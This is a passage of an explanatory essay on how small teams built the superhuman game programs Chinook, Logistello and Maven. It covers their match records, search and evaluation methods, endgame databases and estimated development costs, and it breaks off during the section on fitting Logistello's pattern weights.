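# How small teams built superhuman checkers, Othello and Scrabble programs, and what it cost them

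## What did the three programs achieve, and who built them?

The computer programs Chinook (checkers), Logistello (Othello) and Maven (Scrabble) each overtook the best human players of their game during the 1990s. Jonathan Schaeffer's small group at the University of Alberta, in Canada, wrote Chinook. Logistello was essentially the work of one programmer, Michael Buro, and Maven of another, Brian Sheppard. These projects were small next to Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine with hundreds of special-purpose chips that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They involved few enough people and machines, and little enough money, that we can count what it took to pass the best humans. That count is only useful if the programs really did pass them, and the evidence for this differs a good deal from game to game.

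Each game is a *narrow domain*, a single task with fixed rules and a clear measure of success. The *human range* in such a task runs from the skill of a beginner to that of the best human alive. A program is *superhuman* once it is reliably stronger than the best human players, as matches, ratings or analysis of play can show. Reliability is hard to establish in Scrabble because luck decides many games. In checkers, it matters that the human range includes only living players.

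### The three games

Checkers, or draughts in Britain, starts with twelve men a side on the 32 dark squares of a chessboard. Men move one square diagonally forward. They capture by jumping over an enemy piece to an empty square beyond it, and a player who can jump must do so. A man that reaches the far row becomes a king and can also move backwards. A player with no legal move loses. Most games between experts end in draws, so championship organisers pick the first three moves by lot from 144 openings, and the opponents play each opening twice, swapping sides.

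Othello, which Hasegawa Goro released in Japan in 1973, uses 64 discs, black on one side and white on the other. A player places a disc so that it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line, then turns over the trapped discs. A player who cannot trap any discs passes. The board normally fills up after 60 moves, and whoever has more discs wins. In *Othello*, Murakami (2000), then a two-time world champion, attributes the game's difficulty to the flipping. One move can turn over 18 discs, or discs in all eight directions, so the position a player is trying to picture changes drastically with every move.

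In Scrabble, players draw lettered tiles from a bag, hold seven at a time and build interlocking words on a 15-by-15 board. They score points from letters and premium squares, and using all seven tiles in one turn (a "bingo") earns 50 extra. Neither player can see the other's tiles.

### How a program looks ahead

The encyclopedia article *Game-playing Programs* (2002) attributes the victories over human champions to fast, deep search combined with large stores of knowledge. Search means trying out moves, then the opponent's replies, and so on. A *ply* is one move by one player.

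The basic method for games without hidden information is *alpha-beta search*, which looks ahead through possible moves while skipping lines of play that cannot change the choice. Suppose the program has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has two replies to each. Every resulting position gets a score, high if it is good for the program, so the opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score.

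| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Worth of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | skipped | at most 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Move A guarantees a score of 3. The first reply to B lowers the score to 2, so B cannot be worth more than 2, and the program drops it without examining the second reply. C is worth 4, so the program plays it.

Alpha-beta search can skip far more than one position in six when the tree is deep. With *b* legal moves at every turn and a depth of *d* plies, a full search visits *b*^*d* final positions. If alpha-beta search tries the best moves first, and *d* is even, it visits only 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1. An Othello player has about ten legal moves on average, so a ten-ply search would then visit about 200,000 final positions instead of ten billion. Real programs do not order their moves perfectly, but good ones come close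 enough to look nearly twice as far ahead as a full search in the same time.

The scores come from an *evaluation function*, a formula that estimates how good a position is without searching further. In its simplest form it adds up features of the position, each multiplied by a weight:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

One feature might be the number of extra men, and another the number of safe moves available. Schaeffer gives the scale for checkers in *Man Versus Machine*, his game-by-game account of Chinook's first world championship match in 1992. One man was worth 100 points, a lead of 50 points was serious, and a lead of 75 points meant the game was probably over.

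Two kinds of stored knowledge reduce a program's need for estimates, which can be wrong. One is the *endgame database*, a table of the exact result of every position with few pieces left. In the first game of the 1992 match, Chinook was in a bad position until its search, 21 plies deep, reached a drawn ending of three kings and a man against two kings and two men. The table for that ending was the last one the team had worked on before the match, and it was only three-quarters complete.

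An *opening book* is a stored collection of analysed opening moves. Chinook's included a weak line that the team had copied from a published manual. In game five the program followed that line, got into trouble and, after a further mistake, lost.

A program can also produce knowledge through *self-play*, in which it plays both sides of the board. The programmer uses the results to set the weights of the evaluation function or to extend the opening book. Buro and Sheppard both relied heavily on self-play.

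Alpha-beta search assumes that both players can see everything, which isn't true in Scrabble until the bag is empty, so for most of the game Maven relied on *simulation*. It played out each promising move many times, giving the opponent a plausible random set of tiles each time, and chose the move with the best average result, as Pena (1999) describes in *Scrabble*.

### The record against humans

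These are the programs' main matches against leading players. Othello and Scrabble produced no draws.

| Program | Date | Opponent | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook | December 1990 | Marion Tinsley (exhibition) | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Chinook | August 1992 | Marion Tinsley | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| Chinook | April 1994 | Derek Oldbury | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Chinook | July 1994 | Don Lafferty | 0 | 0 | 18 |
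| Chinook | August 1994 | Marion Tinsley (he withdrew) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Chinook | August 1994 | Don Lafferty | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Chinook | January 1995 | Don Lafferty | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| Logistello | July 1997 | Tetsuya Nakajima | 2 | 0 | – |
| Logistello | August 1997 | Takeshi Murakami | 6 | 0 | – |
| Maven | 1997 | Adam Logan | 0 | 2 | – |
| Maven | March 1998 | Joel Sherman and Matt Graham, as a team | 6 | 3 | – |
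| Maven | July 1998 | Adam Logan | 9 | 5 | – |

**Checkers.** Chinook had by far the hardest opponent, Marion Tinsley, who lost only five games between 1950 and the start of their 1992 match. Chinook earned the right to challenge him by finishing second to him in the 1990 US championship. The American and English federations did not want a program playing for a human title, so Tinsley resigned his title and signed up to play Chinook anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship.

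Tinsley beat Chinook 4–2 in 1992, but two games could have ended differently. One of Chinook's four losses was a forfeit. In game 18 the program stopped responding in a position that is a draw according to published analysis, and the team resigned although the organisers would have let it continue with a backup machine. Tinsley also overlooked a win in game seven that would have widened his margin. Schaeffer had expected to lose 4–0 or 5–1, and said afterwards that "the better player won".

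In the Boston rematch, Tinsley slept badly, felt unwell, and resigned the match and the title after six draws. Chinook became champion without having beaten him in a match. Within days doctors diagnosed Tinsley with cancer, and he died in April 1995. The organisers flew in Don Lafferty, whom the Alberta team considered the second-strongest human, to play Chinook in the next 20 games. The University of Alberta's *Competitions* page lists a further 32-game match with Lafferty in Petal, Mississippi.

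By early 1996 the American Checker Federation rated Chinook at 2712, ahead of Ron King at 2632, Asa Long at 2631 and Lafferty at 2625. On the chess rating scale, a player with a lead of *D* points is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the available points, or about 61 per cent for Chinook against King and 62 per cent against Lafferty. Chinook's actual results against the two men differed much more. Against King, an aggressive player, it had seven wins, no losses and nine draws, or 72 per cent. Against the cautious Lafferty, it had two wins, one loss and 67 draws over the three matches in the table, or 51 per cent.

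This is partly because the best checkers players were already close to perfect play. Against someone who almost never makes a losing mistake, even a flawless program mostly draws. How rarely Chinook lost is therefore better evidence of its strength. In 1992 it lost 7 of 99 tournament and match games. Over 1994 and 1995 it lost one of 196 games, 152 of them against masters and grandmasters, and the team traced that loss to a programming error. By the time it retired from human competition in 1997, its rating lead over the best human had grown to 200 points, which implies an expected score of about three-quarters of the points in games between them.

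So Chinook was very probably superhuman by the mid-1990s, in the sense defined above. But Tinsley's death had lowered the level of the best human checkers players. No later result can show whether the 1994 program was better than a healthy Tinsley.

**Othello.** The claim of superhuman play needs far less hedging here. Logistello won all six games against Murakami, the reigning world champion, at Princeton on 4–7 August 1997. *Othello man machine match* (Althoefer, 1997) reports that each player had two hours of thinking time and that the first three games ended 48–16, 48–16 and 38–26. Murakami gives 55–9 for the fourth and 37–27 for the sixth, which leaves 38–26 for the fifth, since the match total was 264 discs to 120. If the players were equal, a given side would win all six games once in 64 matches, so the match score alone is decent evidence that Logistello was stronger, and none of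 the games was very close.

Surprise does not explain the result either. Buro's page *Frequently asked questions about the match* points out that hundreds of Logistello's games were available for study and that he had published its methods. Murakami studied the games and concluded that his chances were very slim. He later wrote that he would have lost even if he had been ten times stronger. In the fifth game, with 25 squares still empty, Logistello took about three minutes to find a move that guaranteed a win by at least 34–30. At that point, Murakami could tell only that he seemed to be a little behind.

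Programs have much more room to surpass human players in Othello than in checkers. Murakami describes a game from the 1996 world championship in which David Shaman, the 1993 world champion, had five empty squares left and four legal moves, one of which won. He thought for several minutes, missed it and drew. Murakami says most experienced players, himself included, would have done the same.

*Tetsuya Nakajima vs. Logistello* (1997) records that Logistello also won two half-hour games against the new Japanese Meijin, or master, a few days before the Princeton match. Buro's list *Tournament Results* shows that Logistello took 18 first places, some shared, in 25 tournaments. A rival program called Hannibal was also at that level and won four of these tournaments in 1996 and 1997.

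Othello programs probably overtook human players sometime between 1993 and 1997, but the match date is weak evidence of exactly when. According to Murakami, the computer scientist Hans Berliner wrote in 1993 that human players were refusing all computer challenges for fear of losing. Murakami offered to play, but that match fell through, partly for lack of sponsors. Buro approached him in 1995, and the two met only in 1997, after Murakami had won the world title. A human player, Colin Springer, tied with Logistello in a five-round online tournament in 1994, which is evidence against an early date.

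**Scrabble.** Adam Logan was a strong opponent. Older's *Graduate Student Wins Scrabble Championship* reported that he won 24 of 27 games to take the 1996 North American title, and The Daily Princetonian's *Qanat, euripi spell victory for Scrabble king Logan '95* (2005) reported that he became world champion in 2005. Still, the 9–5 score is weak evidence by itself, because a player with an even chance in every game would win nine or more out of fourteen about one time in five. Adding the other two matches in the table makes the score 15–10, which hardly changes that probability.

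Logan led Maven by 98 points near the end of game twelve of their 1998 match. Maven then played MOUTHPART, which earned 100 points, including the bonus for Logan's unplayed tiles, and won 440–438. If Logan had won that game, the match would have ended 8–6.

Analysis of the moves is better evidence than the score because it removes most of the luck of drawing tiles. Maven lost about nine points a game through mistakes in the match, and Logan lost about 40. The analysis is not fully independent, because it relies on the analysts' view of the best move, which computer simulation helped to form.

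Maven may have passed the best humans long before 1998. In December 1986 it won eight of ten games against a strong field and came second on a tie-break. Sheppard claims in a magazine article about the program that a single day of self-play took its evaluation function past the human champions of the time. He built Maven, so this is a judgement of his own work, and ten games are too few to confirm it. If he is right, much of the later work widened a lead Maven already had, and counting all the effort up to the 1998 match would overstate what it took to pass the best humans.

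### Who built them

Of the three programs, only Chinook was academic: it was a University of Alberta project from its start in 1989 to its retirement, with outside help.

Logistello, the program that beat Murakami, was developed partly at a university and partly at a company. Buro wrote it for his doctorate at the University of Paderborn in Germany, according to the web page *Logistello*. He then moved to the NEC Research Institute, a corporate laboratory in Princeton, and says in *About the players* that he improved the program's techniques considerably there.

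Sheppard took the opposite route, earning his doctorate after he had built Maven and worked in industry. He had a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Harvard and started on Scrabble programs in 1983 and on Maven in 1986. By the time of his article, he was director of technology at Hasbro Interactive, a games company. Universiteit Maastricht (2002) announced that he would defend his thesis, *Towards Perfect Play of Scrabble*, on 5 July 2002, four years after the second Logan match. Schaeffer was one of his two supervisors.

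### Own cost and full cost

Because the programs were built in different settings, it is easy to compare their costs wrongly. Records show university grants, but they usually omit the evenings a programmer spent on the work and may omit a borrowed computer. Two measures help to avoid this mistake.

*Own cost* is what a team itself spent on salaries, grants and equipment. *Full cost* also includes lent machines, volunteers' time and existing work by others that the team used. The eight-processor computer that Silicon Graphics provided for Chinook in 1992 counts only towards full cost, as does the labour behind the printed Scrabble dictionary from which Sheppard typed his word list. The price of the book is part of own cost. Labour is easiest to compare in *person-years* of 2,000 working hours each. Two people who each work ten hours a week for 50 weeks put in half a person-year, whether or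 not anyone pays them.

Proving a program's strength also cost money, though this spending did not make the programs any stronger. NEC paid for Murakami's trip to Princeton, where the prize money was $4,000. The prize money in London in 1992 was $10,000.

Full cost also needs a limit. A workable rule is to include what a team took over for its particular game, such as opening analysis, word lists or another program's data, and to leave out general methods that were open to everyone. Alpha-beta search, for example, was decades old by the 1990s and free for anyone to use, and counting its invention would mean counting the invention of the computer too.

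## What did it take to build Chinook?

In the winter of 1988 Joe Culberson and Duane Szafron, two computer scientists at the University of Alberta, asked their colleague Jonathan Schaeffer what had become of computer checkers. Schaeffer (2009) recalls in *One Jump Ahead*, his book about the project, that the three began meeting for an hour a week to find out whether they could solve the game, which means working out what happens if neither player makes a mistake. Culberson calculated that there are about 500 billion billion ways to place the pieces. Schaeffer tried to count the positions with all 24 pieces on the board that could arise in play. He expected a few thousand, but his program had found a few million when he stopped it after an hour.

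Four months of meetings would have taken the three men only about 50 hours combined, not counting the time for programming. By the end, the group had a fairly sophisticated program for studying checkers, though it could not yet play a complete game.

Work paused in April 1989 while Schaeffer organised a world computer chess championship, and started in earnest on 2 June, two days after that event ended. The immediate goal was to enter the Computer Olympiad, a contest between programs in London that August. Fourteen months after the June start, Chinook came second to Marion Tinsley in the US championship.

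Schaeffer could move this fast partly because he had already spent ten years on chess programs. His latest, Phoenix, had tied for first place in the 1986 world computer chess championship and could divide its search among up to thirty computers. Chess and checkers programs use the same basic search, so much of this experience carried over. No count of the hours spent on Chinook includes this earlier work. The search methods were public, but a newcomer would have needed time to learn to use them as well as he did.

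According to the Chinook project's *Authors* page, Schaeffer led the project and wrote most of the program. Culberson wrote the first version of the endgame database code. Robert Lake made that code more general and used it to build the eight-piece databases. Paul Lu developed the parallel search, which divides the work among several processors. Norman Treloar, the group's checkers expert, supplied most of the checkers knowledge, and Martin Bryant, an Englishman who wrote the rival program Colossus, supplied most of the opening book. Steve Sutphen kept the hardware running. Szafron and Brent Knight also belonged to the early team, and *A World Championship Caliber Checkers Program* (Schaeffer, Culberson et al., 1992) names both among its six authors.

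The team did not need a champion among its members. Propp's *Chinook* (1997), an eyewitness account of the 1994 title match, describes Bryant as a moderate club player and the best of the four team members there. Schaeffer called himself a rank amateur. When the program's evaluation showed it winning and the team could not see why, they sometimes had to ask an expert.

### The search

Under tournament conditions, Chinook had to play thirty moves an hour. In 1992 it searched at least 19 plies ahead on average, and further along lines that seemed interesting. In 1994 it searched two plies deeper. Propp gives lower figures, 17 plies for 1992 and 19 for 1994, but the same gain.

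Most of that gain came from a better computer. The 1994 machine had sixteen processors instead of eight, and each was about five times as fast, so it had about ten times the raw computing power. If all of that went into depth, each extra ply took roughly three times as much computing, since √10 is about 3.2. In practice some of the power was wasted, because the processors searched different branches and a position with only a few legal moves did not always provide enough work for all sixteen. Propp could see this on a display on the front of the computer that showed how busy each processor was.

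The team's experiments suggested that searching even deeper would add little. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, report an important class of positions in which even a 50-ply search is not enough, and Tinsley could correctly judge some that took more than 60 plies to solve. The program needed the right knowledge to play these positions well.

One game is some evidence on the other side. Chinook's only loss of 1994 and 1995 came against Don Lafferty in Boston, after the main computer developed a fault and the team switched to a smaller backup that could not look as far ahead. According to Propp, the program made a greedy move in a position that the published literature covered. A deeper search or a larger opening book might have saved the game. The team itself blamed a programming error, so I would not treat this game as strong evidence either way.

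Better software was a cheaper way to improve the search. The team wrote a program to find positions in which the evaluation function was badly wrong because of a hidden tactic, then looked for what those positions had in common. One kind of tactic caused about half the errors, and two others caused another quarter.

The two-for-one caused the most trouble. In this tactic, a player gives up one man, the opponent has to capture it, and the player then jumps two men in return. A fixed rule for spotting every two-for-one would have to account for 28 of the 32 squares, and the team kept finding exceptions to the rules it tried to write. Searching for the tactic in every position would have been too slow.

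So they did the searching in advance. They reduced the relevant features of a position to 8 million possible cases, ran a small search on each, and stored whether the tactic worked as a single bit, which made a table of one megabyte. During a game, the program looks up the current case. If the bit is set, it searches further instead of assuming that it has won a man, because the opponent may have a two-for-one of their own or some other compensation. Together with simple patterns for the two rarer tactics, this *tactical table* removed about three-quarters of the major evaluation errors, but they first had to find out where those errors came from.

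### The evaluation function

Schaeffer and Lake count 25 components in Chinook's evaluation function, with a separate set of weights for each of four phases of the game. That makes at least 100 weights, and probably several times as many, because most components had their own internal weights. The programmers defined the components and set the weights by hand, after long discussions with a checkers expert.

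The team tried to automate the tuning of the evaluation function's weights with linear equations, neural networks (adjustable formulas that learn from examples) and genetic algorithms (which mix and vary good sets of weights to look for better ones). None of these did as well as hand tuning, although similar methods had already worked in Othello and backgammon. Afterward, the team said it never wanted to tune an evaluation function by hand again.

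It is not clear why automatic tuning failed. One possible reason is that strong checkers players draw most of their games, so the results give little information about which positions were better. In Othello, nearly every game has a winner, and the final disc count shows the margin. This is a guess, and the team may not have found the right method.

Hand tuning also left mistakes in the program. After losing to Tinsley in 1992, the team tested every component separately and found some glaring errors, including a few that could have lost a game. Alpha-beta search makes such errors hard to notice, because a wrong score has a visible effect only if it survives comparison with all the other scores and changes the value of a move at the top of the search. Most wrong scores don't, so a bug can go unnoticed for years.

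After this cleanup, the evaluation function stayed much as it had been in 1992. It had been the program's weak part from early on. In *Reviving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues (1991) call knowledge the program's Achilles' heel, but add that the endgame databases made up for much of this weakness. Most of the machine time went into those databases.

### The endgame databases

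The team built its endgame databases by working backwards from finished games. It first solved every position with one piece, then every position with two, and so on. Lake, Schaeffer and Lu, in *Solving Large Retrograde Analysis Problems Using a Network of Workstations*, describe the procedure for each new number of pieces:

1. Mark every position as unknown.
2. Settle the positions in which the player to move can capture. Captures are compulsory and leave fewer pieces on the board, so the results are already in the smaller databases. About half of all positions fall into this group.
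3. Go through the other positions. If any move leaves the opponent in a lost position, the player to move wins. If every move leaves the opponent in a won position, the player to move loses.
4. Repeat step 3 until a pass settles nothing new.
5. Mark everything that is still unknown as a draw, since neither player can force a win.

Suppose each player has one king. On the first pass, the program marks a position as a win if the player to move can jump the other king, which ends the game at once. On the next pass, it marks a position as a loss if every move lets the opponent jump. On the pass after that, it marks a position as a win if the player to move can force the opponent into one of those lost positions. Each pass reaches positions further from the end of the game.

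The method is simple, but the number of positions grows quickly with the number of pieces, from 2.5 billion with six pieces to 35 billion with seven and 406 billion with eight. At two bits per position, the eight-piece database would have needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory, and one workstation of the time would have taken decades to compute it.

Lake and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the problem into pieces that could be solved in order. They first separated positions by the number of black and white pieces. A man can become a king but a king can never become a man, so play within each group can only move towards positions with more kings, and the team could solve the positions with the most kings first. A man also never moves backwards, so they could divide the positions again by how far each side's leading man had advanced. Finally, they split the work into jobs of about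 10 million positions or fewer.

This made it much easier to borrow computers. Each job needed only a few megabytes of memory at a time, so an ordinary workstation could run it with little disruption to its usual users. The team ran as many as 90 workstations at once.

Managing the calculation by hand across 30 or more machines took a significant amount of someone's time every day, so the team wrote a program that assigned jobs from a list. Another program checked every machine once a minute, because one crashed machine could hold up many others that were waiting for its results.

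The databases grew as follows:

| Date | Positions covered | Number of positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | All with up to six pieces | 2.7 billion |
| August 1992 | All with up to seven, and a small part of the eight-piece positions | 40 billion |
| August 1994 | All with up to seven, and four pieces against four | 148 billion |
| By 1996 | All with up to eight | 440 billion |

Other sources give slightly different figures. Propp says the database reached 250 billion positions on 25 August 1994, the last day of the Boston games. He was probably counting everything the team had computed, including parts the program did not use in the matches. Schaeffer, Bjornsson and colleagues say in *Building the Checkers 10-piece Endgame Databases* that the eight-piece databases were finished in 1993. This is hard to reconcile with Propp's account, in which Lake planned to go home after the Boston games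 and keep adding positions.

The University of Alberta's *Creating the Illusion of Intelligence* reports that in the summer of 1993, about 100 computers in Alberta and at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California were adding 300 to 400 million positions a day. At that rate, the 111 billion positions with four pieces against four would take nine months to a year, or roughly 75 to 100 machine-years. The true computing time was lower, because the machines worked on checkers only when nobody else needed them.

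After the 1992 match, the team found errors in some of the databases. Chinook's draw in its first game against Tinsley turned out to depend on wrong entries. The team had to repair the databases before extending them.

The finished tables also had to fit on a disk and be quick to read during a game. Storing five positions in each byte would have taken 30 gigabytes for the 1994 version, and the match computer had 10. Lake and colleagues left out every position with a capture available, because a one-ply search recovers its value from the rest of the database. They also left out positions where the side not to move could capture if it were its turn, which make up another quarter. They filled these gaps with whichever result was most common in that part of the table, creating long runs of one value that take little space to store. This fitted 150 billion positions into about 5.5 billion bytes.

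In most games, Chinook could work out the final result within the first ten moves, and it was usually a draw. A program that treats all draws as equal may pick one that is easy for a human to hold, so the team had Chinook run a short search with the databases switched off and score drawn positions by how promising they looked. A difficult draw could be worth up to a third of a man. Schaeffer and Lake call this method the biggest software advance of the preceding two years. In the April 1994 match against Derek Oldbury, Chinook won three games that it had already announced as drawn.

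### The opening book

Chinook's greatest weakness in 1992 was the opening. Opening mistakes led to three of its four losses to Tinsley, and the fourth was the forfeit. Fixing this from scratch would have meant typing in and checking much of the published checkers literature, which goes back more than a century.

Bryant had already done much of this for Colossus, which Propp ranks as the world's second-best checkers program at the time. Over the years he had collected opening moves from the literature and used Colossus to check many of them. But Colossus was weak in the endgame. Schaeffer offered Bryant the database of all positions with up to six pieces for use in Colossus, in exchange for Bryant's opening book for Chinook.

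The Alberta team lost almost nothing in the exchange, since it kept its own copy of the database and had by then moved on to eight pieces. The exchange did help a competitor, Colossus, but that was a commercial program for personal computers and the team's aim was to beat Tinsley, so their goals conflicted little.

Chinook then spent several months checking the new book, searching every position at least 19 plies deep using the endgame databases. This led to corrections in several hundred positions, mostly where human analysts had misjudged an ending and one side had missed a draw. By 1994 the program had about twelve times as much opening knowledge as in 1992. Schaeffer and Lake put the book at 60,000 positions in their 1996 paper, which would mean the 1992 version had around 5,000.

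The team also used the checking to look for *cooks*, which is what checkers players call good moves that an opponent has never studied. Tinsley knew the literature extremely well, so a cook offered the best chance of beating him. The computer flagged more than 2,000 candidates, and people judged each one by how likely it was to come up in a game and how much it might gain. Fewer than 100 deserved further study. The team ended up with strong winning chances prepared in eight of the 144 openings, and about 30 other new moves that led to a draw but might provoke a mistake.

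How long this took is not recorded with the figures, but 2,000 candidates would have taken roughly 500 hours, or a quarter of a person-year, at 15 minutes each, and a full person-year at an hour each. The preparation was meant for Tinsley, but he withdrew after six games, so most of it was never used against him. Chinook won a game against Lafferty the following week with one of the cooks.

### Money and machines

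In the acknowledgements of his book, Schaeffer thanks eight sources of support for the original project. Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) and the University of Alberta's Central Research Fund come first, along with his department. The others are Silicon Graphics, IBM, Lawrence Livermore, the Netherlands Organization for Scientific Research and the computer science department at Maastricht, where he spent the six months before the 1994 match.

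Schaeffer and Lake acknowledge NSERC grant OGP-8173 but do not give its value, and the University of Alberta's 1993 profile mentions grants from NSERC and IBM without giving the amounts. Any dollar total for the team's own cost would therefore be invented. Even the exact amounts would not settle that cost, because a grant to Schaeffer may also have paid for research unrelated to checkers.

Money seems to have been short. Propp writes that the organisers in Boston covered only Schaeffer's expenses, so Schaeffer paid for his teammates' food and lodging from grant money, and some of them stayed with friends to keep costs down. The team also expected to run out of disk space at 450 billion positions and had no money to buy more.

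Schaeffer puts the price of the main computer of 1992, an eight-processor Silicon Graphics machine, at $300,000. Propp calls the main computer of 1994, a sixteen-processor Challenge, a half-million-dollar machine. Silicon Graphics sponsored the 1992 match and lent the team the Challenge and the smaller backup. The Challenge went back to the company after the Boston match.

The team had the machines for only a short time, so adding the full $800,000 to Chinook's cost would be misleading. If a $500,000 computer has a useful life of three years, each month of use costs about $14,000. On the same basis, the 1992 machine costs a little over $8,000 a month. Even six months with each would come to about $133,000. But a team without a friendly manufacturer might have had to buy or rent such a machine, or play with a slower one.

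The computing time for the databases is harder to price. It came from Alberta, Livermore and Switzerland, and Propp says that hundreds of computers around the world were also used in the last weeks before the match. The night before the first game, the Livermore machines computed another half a billion positions and sent them to Boston by telephone line. Schaeffer's *About Me* page at the University of Alberta says that no comparable computing was available to researchers in Canada. The owners lost little by lending idle machines, but paying for the same time would have been expensive.

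| Resource | Counts towards | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried work at Alberta | Own cost | Part of the hours estimated below |
| Research grants | Own cost | Funders named, amounts not given |
| Travel and lodging in Boston | Own cost | Partly paid from grants |
| Silicon Graphics computer, 1992 | Full cost only | Price $300,000 |
| Silicon Graphics Challenge, 1994 | Full cost only | Price about $500,000 |
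| Idle time on outside computers | Full cost only | About 100 machines in 1993, including some at Alberta |
| Bryant's opening book | Full cost only | Several years of collecting, obtained by exchange |

### How many person-years?

The best available estimate of the labour is rough. Propp writes that Schaeffer, Bryant, Lake and Lu had together put in "tens of thousands of hours" by August 1994, which would be 10 to 20 person-years if it means 20,000 to 40,000 hours.

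The upper end looks too high. Four people working full-time from June 1989 to August 1994, a little over five years, would have put in about 42,000 hours, but these four did not work full-time for the whole period. Schaeffer was a professor with other duties and research. Lu was a student, first in Alberta and later in Toronto. Bryant had a job as a programmer in England and joined only after the 1992 match. Lake's name is not on the team's 1991 and 1992 papers, which suggests that he arrived later than the others.

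A rough sum of each person's time gives a lower number. I assume Schaeffer spent half his time on Chinook until the end of 1993 and all of it in the six months before the match, or about 2.8 person-years. I also assume Lake worked full-time for two and a half years, Lu half-time for four years, and Bryant quarter-time for two. The total is just under eight person-years, or nearly 16,000 hours. These shares are guesses, and the team may have worked longer hours than in a normal job. Propp says they kept going until past midnight on the eve of the first game in Boston. Still, I find something near 10 person-years much easier to believe than 20.

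Propp's figure covers only the four people in Boston. It leaves out Culberson, Szafron, Treloar, Knight and Sutphen, who would add two and a half person-years if each worked half a person-year. It is also unclear whether Propp included the years Bryant spent on his opening book before the exchange. Those years belong in the total effort either way, as does the work behind the older checkers literature from which Bryant took most of the moves, though nobody can say how many hours that work took.

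At an assumed $50,000 per person-year in salary and overheads, ten person-years would come to $500,000, about the price of the Challenge. The university would not have paid all of this, because Bryant was not on its payroll.

The total also depends on how strong an opponent the program has to beat. After only fourteen months of work, Chinook drew all four of its games with Tinsley in the 1990 US championship and finished ahead of everyone else. It was not yet reliably better than the other grandmasters, and Lafferty beat it in tournament games in both 1991 and 1993. But most of the person-years, nearly all of the endgame databases and both expensive computers came after the 1990 championship, when the team was preparing for Tinsley.

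## How did one person build Logistello?

Chinook's team spent much of its effort setting weights by hand and collecting opening moves from the literature. Michael Buro had computers do both jobs for Logistello, which is a large part of why he could build it alone. He didn't need to be a strong player either. In *Frequently asked questions about the match* he calls himself "a lousy Othello player" who doesn't dare to interfere with the program's choice of openings.

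### Seven years of development

Buro's development log, on his web page *Logistello*, starts in 1991. He says he worked on the code itself from 1992 to 1998.

| Year | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 1991 | First experiments with combining features statistically |
| 1992 | Search for features that were informative and quick to compute |
| 1993 | Tables of board patterns; first tournament win |
| 1994 | ProbCut, a way of skipping unpromising lines; an opening book that learns |
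| 1995 | Larger patterns; faster endgame search; a new method for the book |
| 1996 | Multi-ProbCut, a stronger form of ProbCut; repair of a major bug |
| 1997 | New evaluation function; recomputed opening book; match against Murakami |
| 1998 | Retirement from tournaments in January |

Buro listed the University of Paderborn as his address on the ProbCut paper (Buro, 1995) but the NEC Research Institute on another paper from that year, so he probably moved to Princeton during 1995. He had finished his thesis in 1994. By then he had early versions of the program's three main methods: the pattern tables, the selective search and the learning book.

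The work was messier than it looks in the table. In his notes to the source code, which he released in 2002, Buro mentions "a zillion tools" for converting game files, computing statistics, fitting weights, improving the book and running tournaments. He could hardly tell which files the program still used. Like the Chinook team, he also had bugs that were hard to spot. In November 1996 he fixed a major one in how he estimated the program's tables, and the corrected version won 57 per cent of its games against the old one. It isn't clear how long the bug had been there.

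### The evaluation function

The number of discs on each side is a poor guide to who is winning at Othello, because one move can turn over so many of them. Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, lists three things that matter more:

- **Stability.** The opponent can never flip a stable disc, such as one in a corner.
- **Mobility.** A player with few legal moves may soon have to give up a corner.
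- **Parity.** The player who moves last, on the whole board or in a separate empty region, gains discs there and leaves the opponent no reply.

Instead of writing a formula for each of these, Buro divided the board into overlapping pieces, called *patterns*, and used data to estimate the value of each arrangement of discs. Two earlier programs, IAGO and BILL, already had tables of values for the edges. Buro extended the tables to other parts of the board and replaced the ad hoc values with statistically fitted ones.

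His patterns were the diagonals of four to eight squares, the rows and columns that don't lie on an edge, and three shapes around the edges and corners. These shapes were a whole edge plus the two squares diagonally inside its corners, a three-by-three corner block, and a two-by-five corner block. The diagonals, rows and columns capture mobility fairly well, since a legal move depends on a straight run of opposing discs. The other shapes cover the tactics near the corners.

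Each square can hold a white disc, a black disc or nothing. A line of eight squares therefore has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible configurations, and a pattern of ten squares has 59,049. The program keeps a weight for each configuration. It divides the game into 13 stages of about four moves each and has separate tables for each stage, because the value of a configuration changes as the board fills up.

To evaluate a position *p*, the program looks up one weight for each piece of the board and adds them:

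score(*p*) = *T*₁[*c*₁] + *T*₂[*c*₂] + … + *T*₄₆[*c*₄₆] + parity

Here *c*₁ is the configuration in the first piece of the board, and *T*₁ is the table for that piece at the current stage. Pieces with the same shape and equivalent places on the board, such as the four edges, share a table. The last term depends on whether the number of empty squares is odd or even. The evaluation takes 46 table lookups and some additions but no multiplication, so it is very fast.

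An invented evaluation function with two small patterns shows how the lookup works. One pattern covers three squares along an edge, starting at the corner, and the other covers a diagonal of four squares. Each square becomes a digit, 0 for a white disc, 1 for an empty square and 2 for a black disc, and the digits form a base-three number that identifies the entry to look up. If the edge squares are black, black and empty, the entry is number 2×9 + 2×3 + 1 = 25. If the diagonal squares are white, white, black and empty, the entry is number 0×27 + 0×9 + 2×3 + 1 = 7.

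| Pattern | Digits | Table entry | Weight, in discs for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 2, 2, 1 | 25 | +6 |
| Diagonal | 0, 0, 2, 1 | 7 | −1.5 |
| Score | | | +4.5 |

So this function predicts that Black will win by 4.5 discs.

### Fitting the weights

The weights come from *linear regression*, which looks for the values that bring the predictions as close as possible to known results. If *r*ₖ is the result of training position *p*ₖ, and there are *N* positions, the fit minimises the average squared error:

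*E* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*r*ₖ − score(*p*ₖ))²

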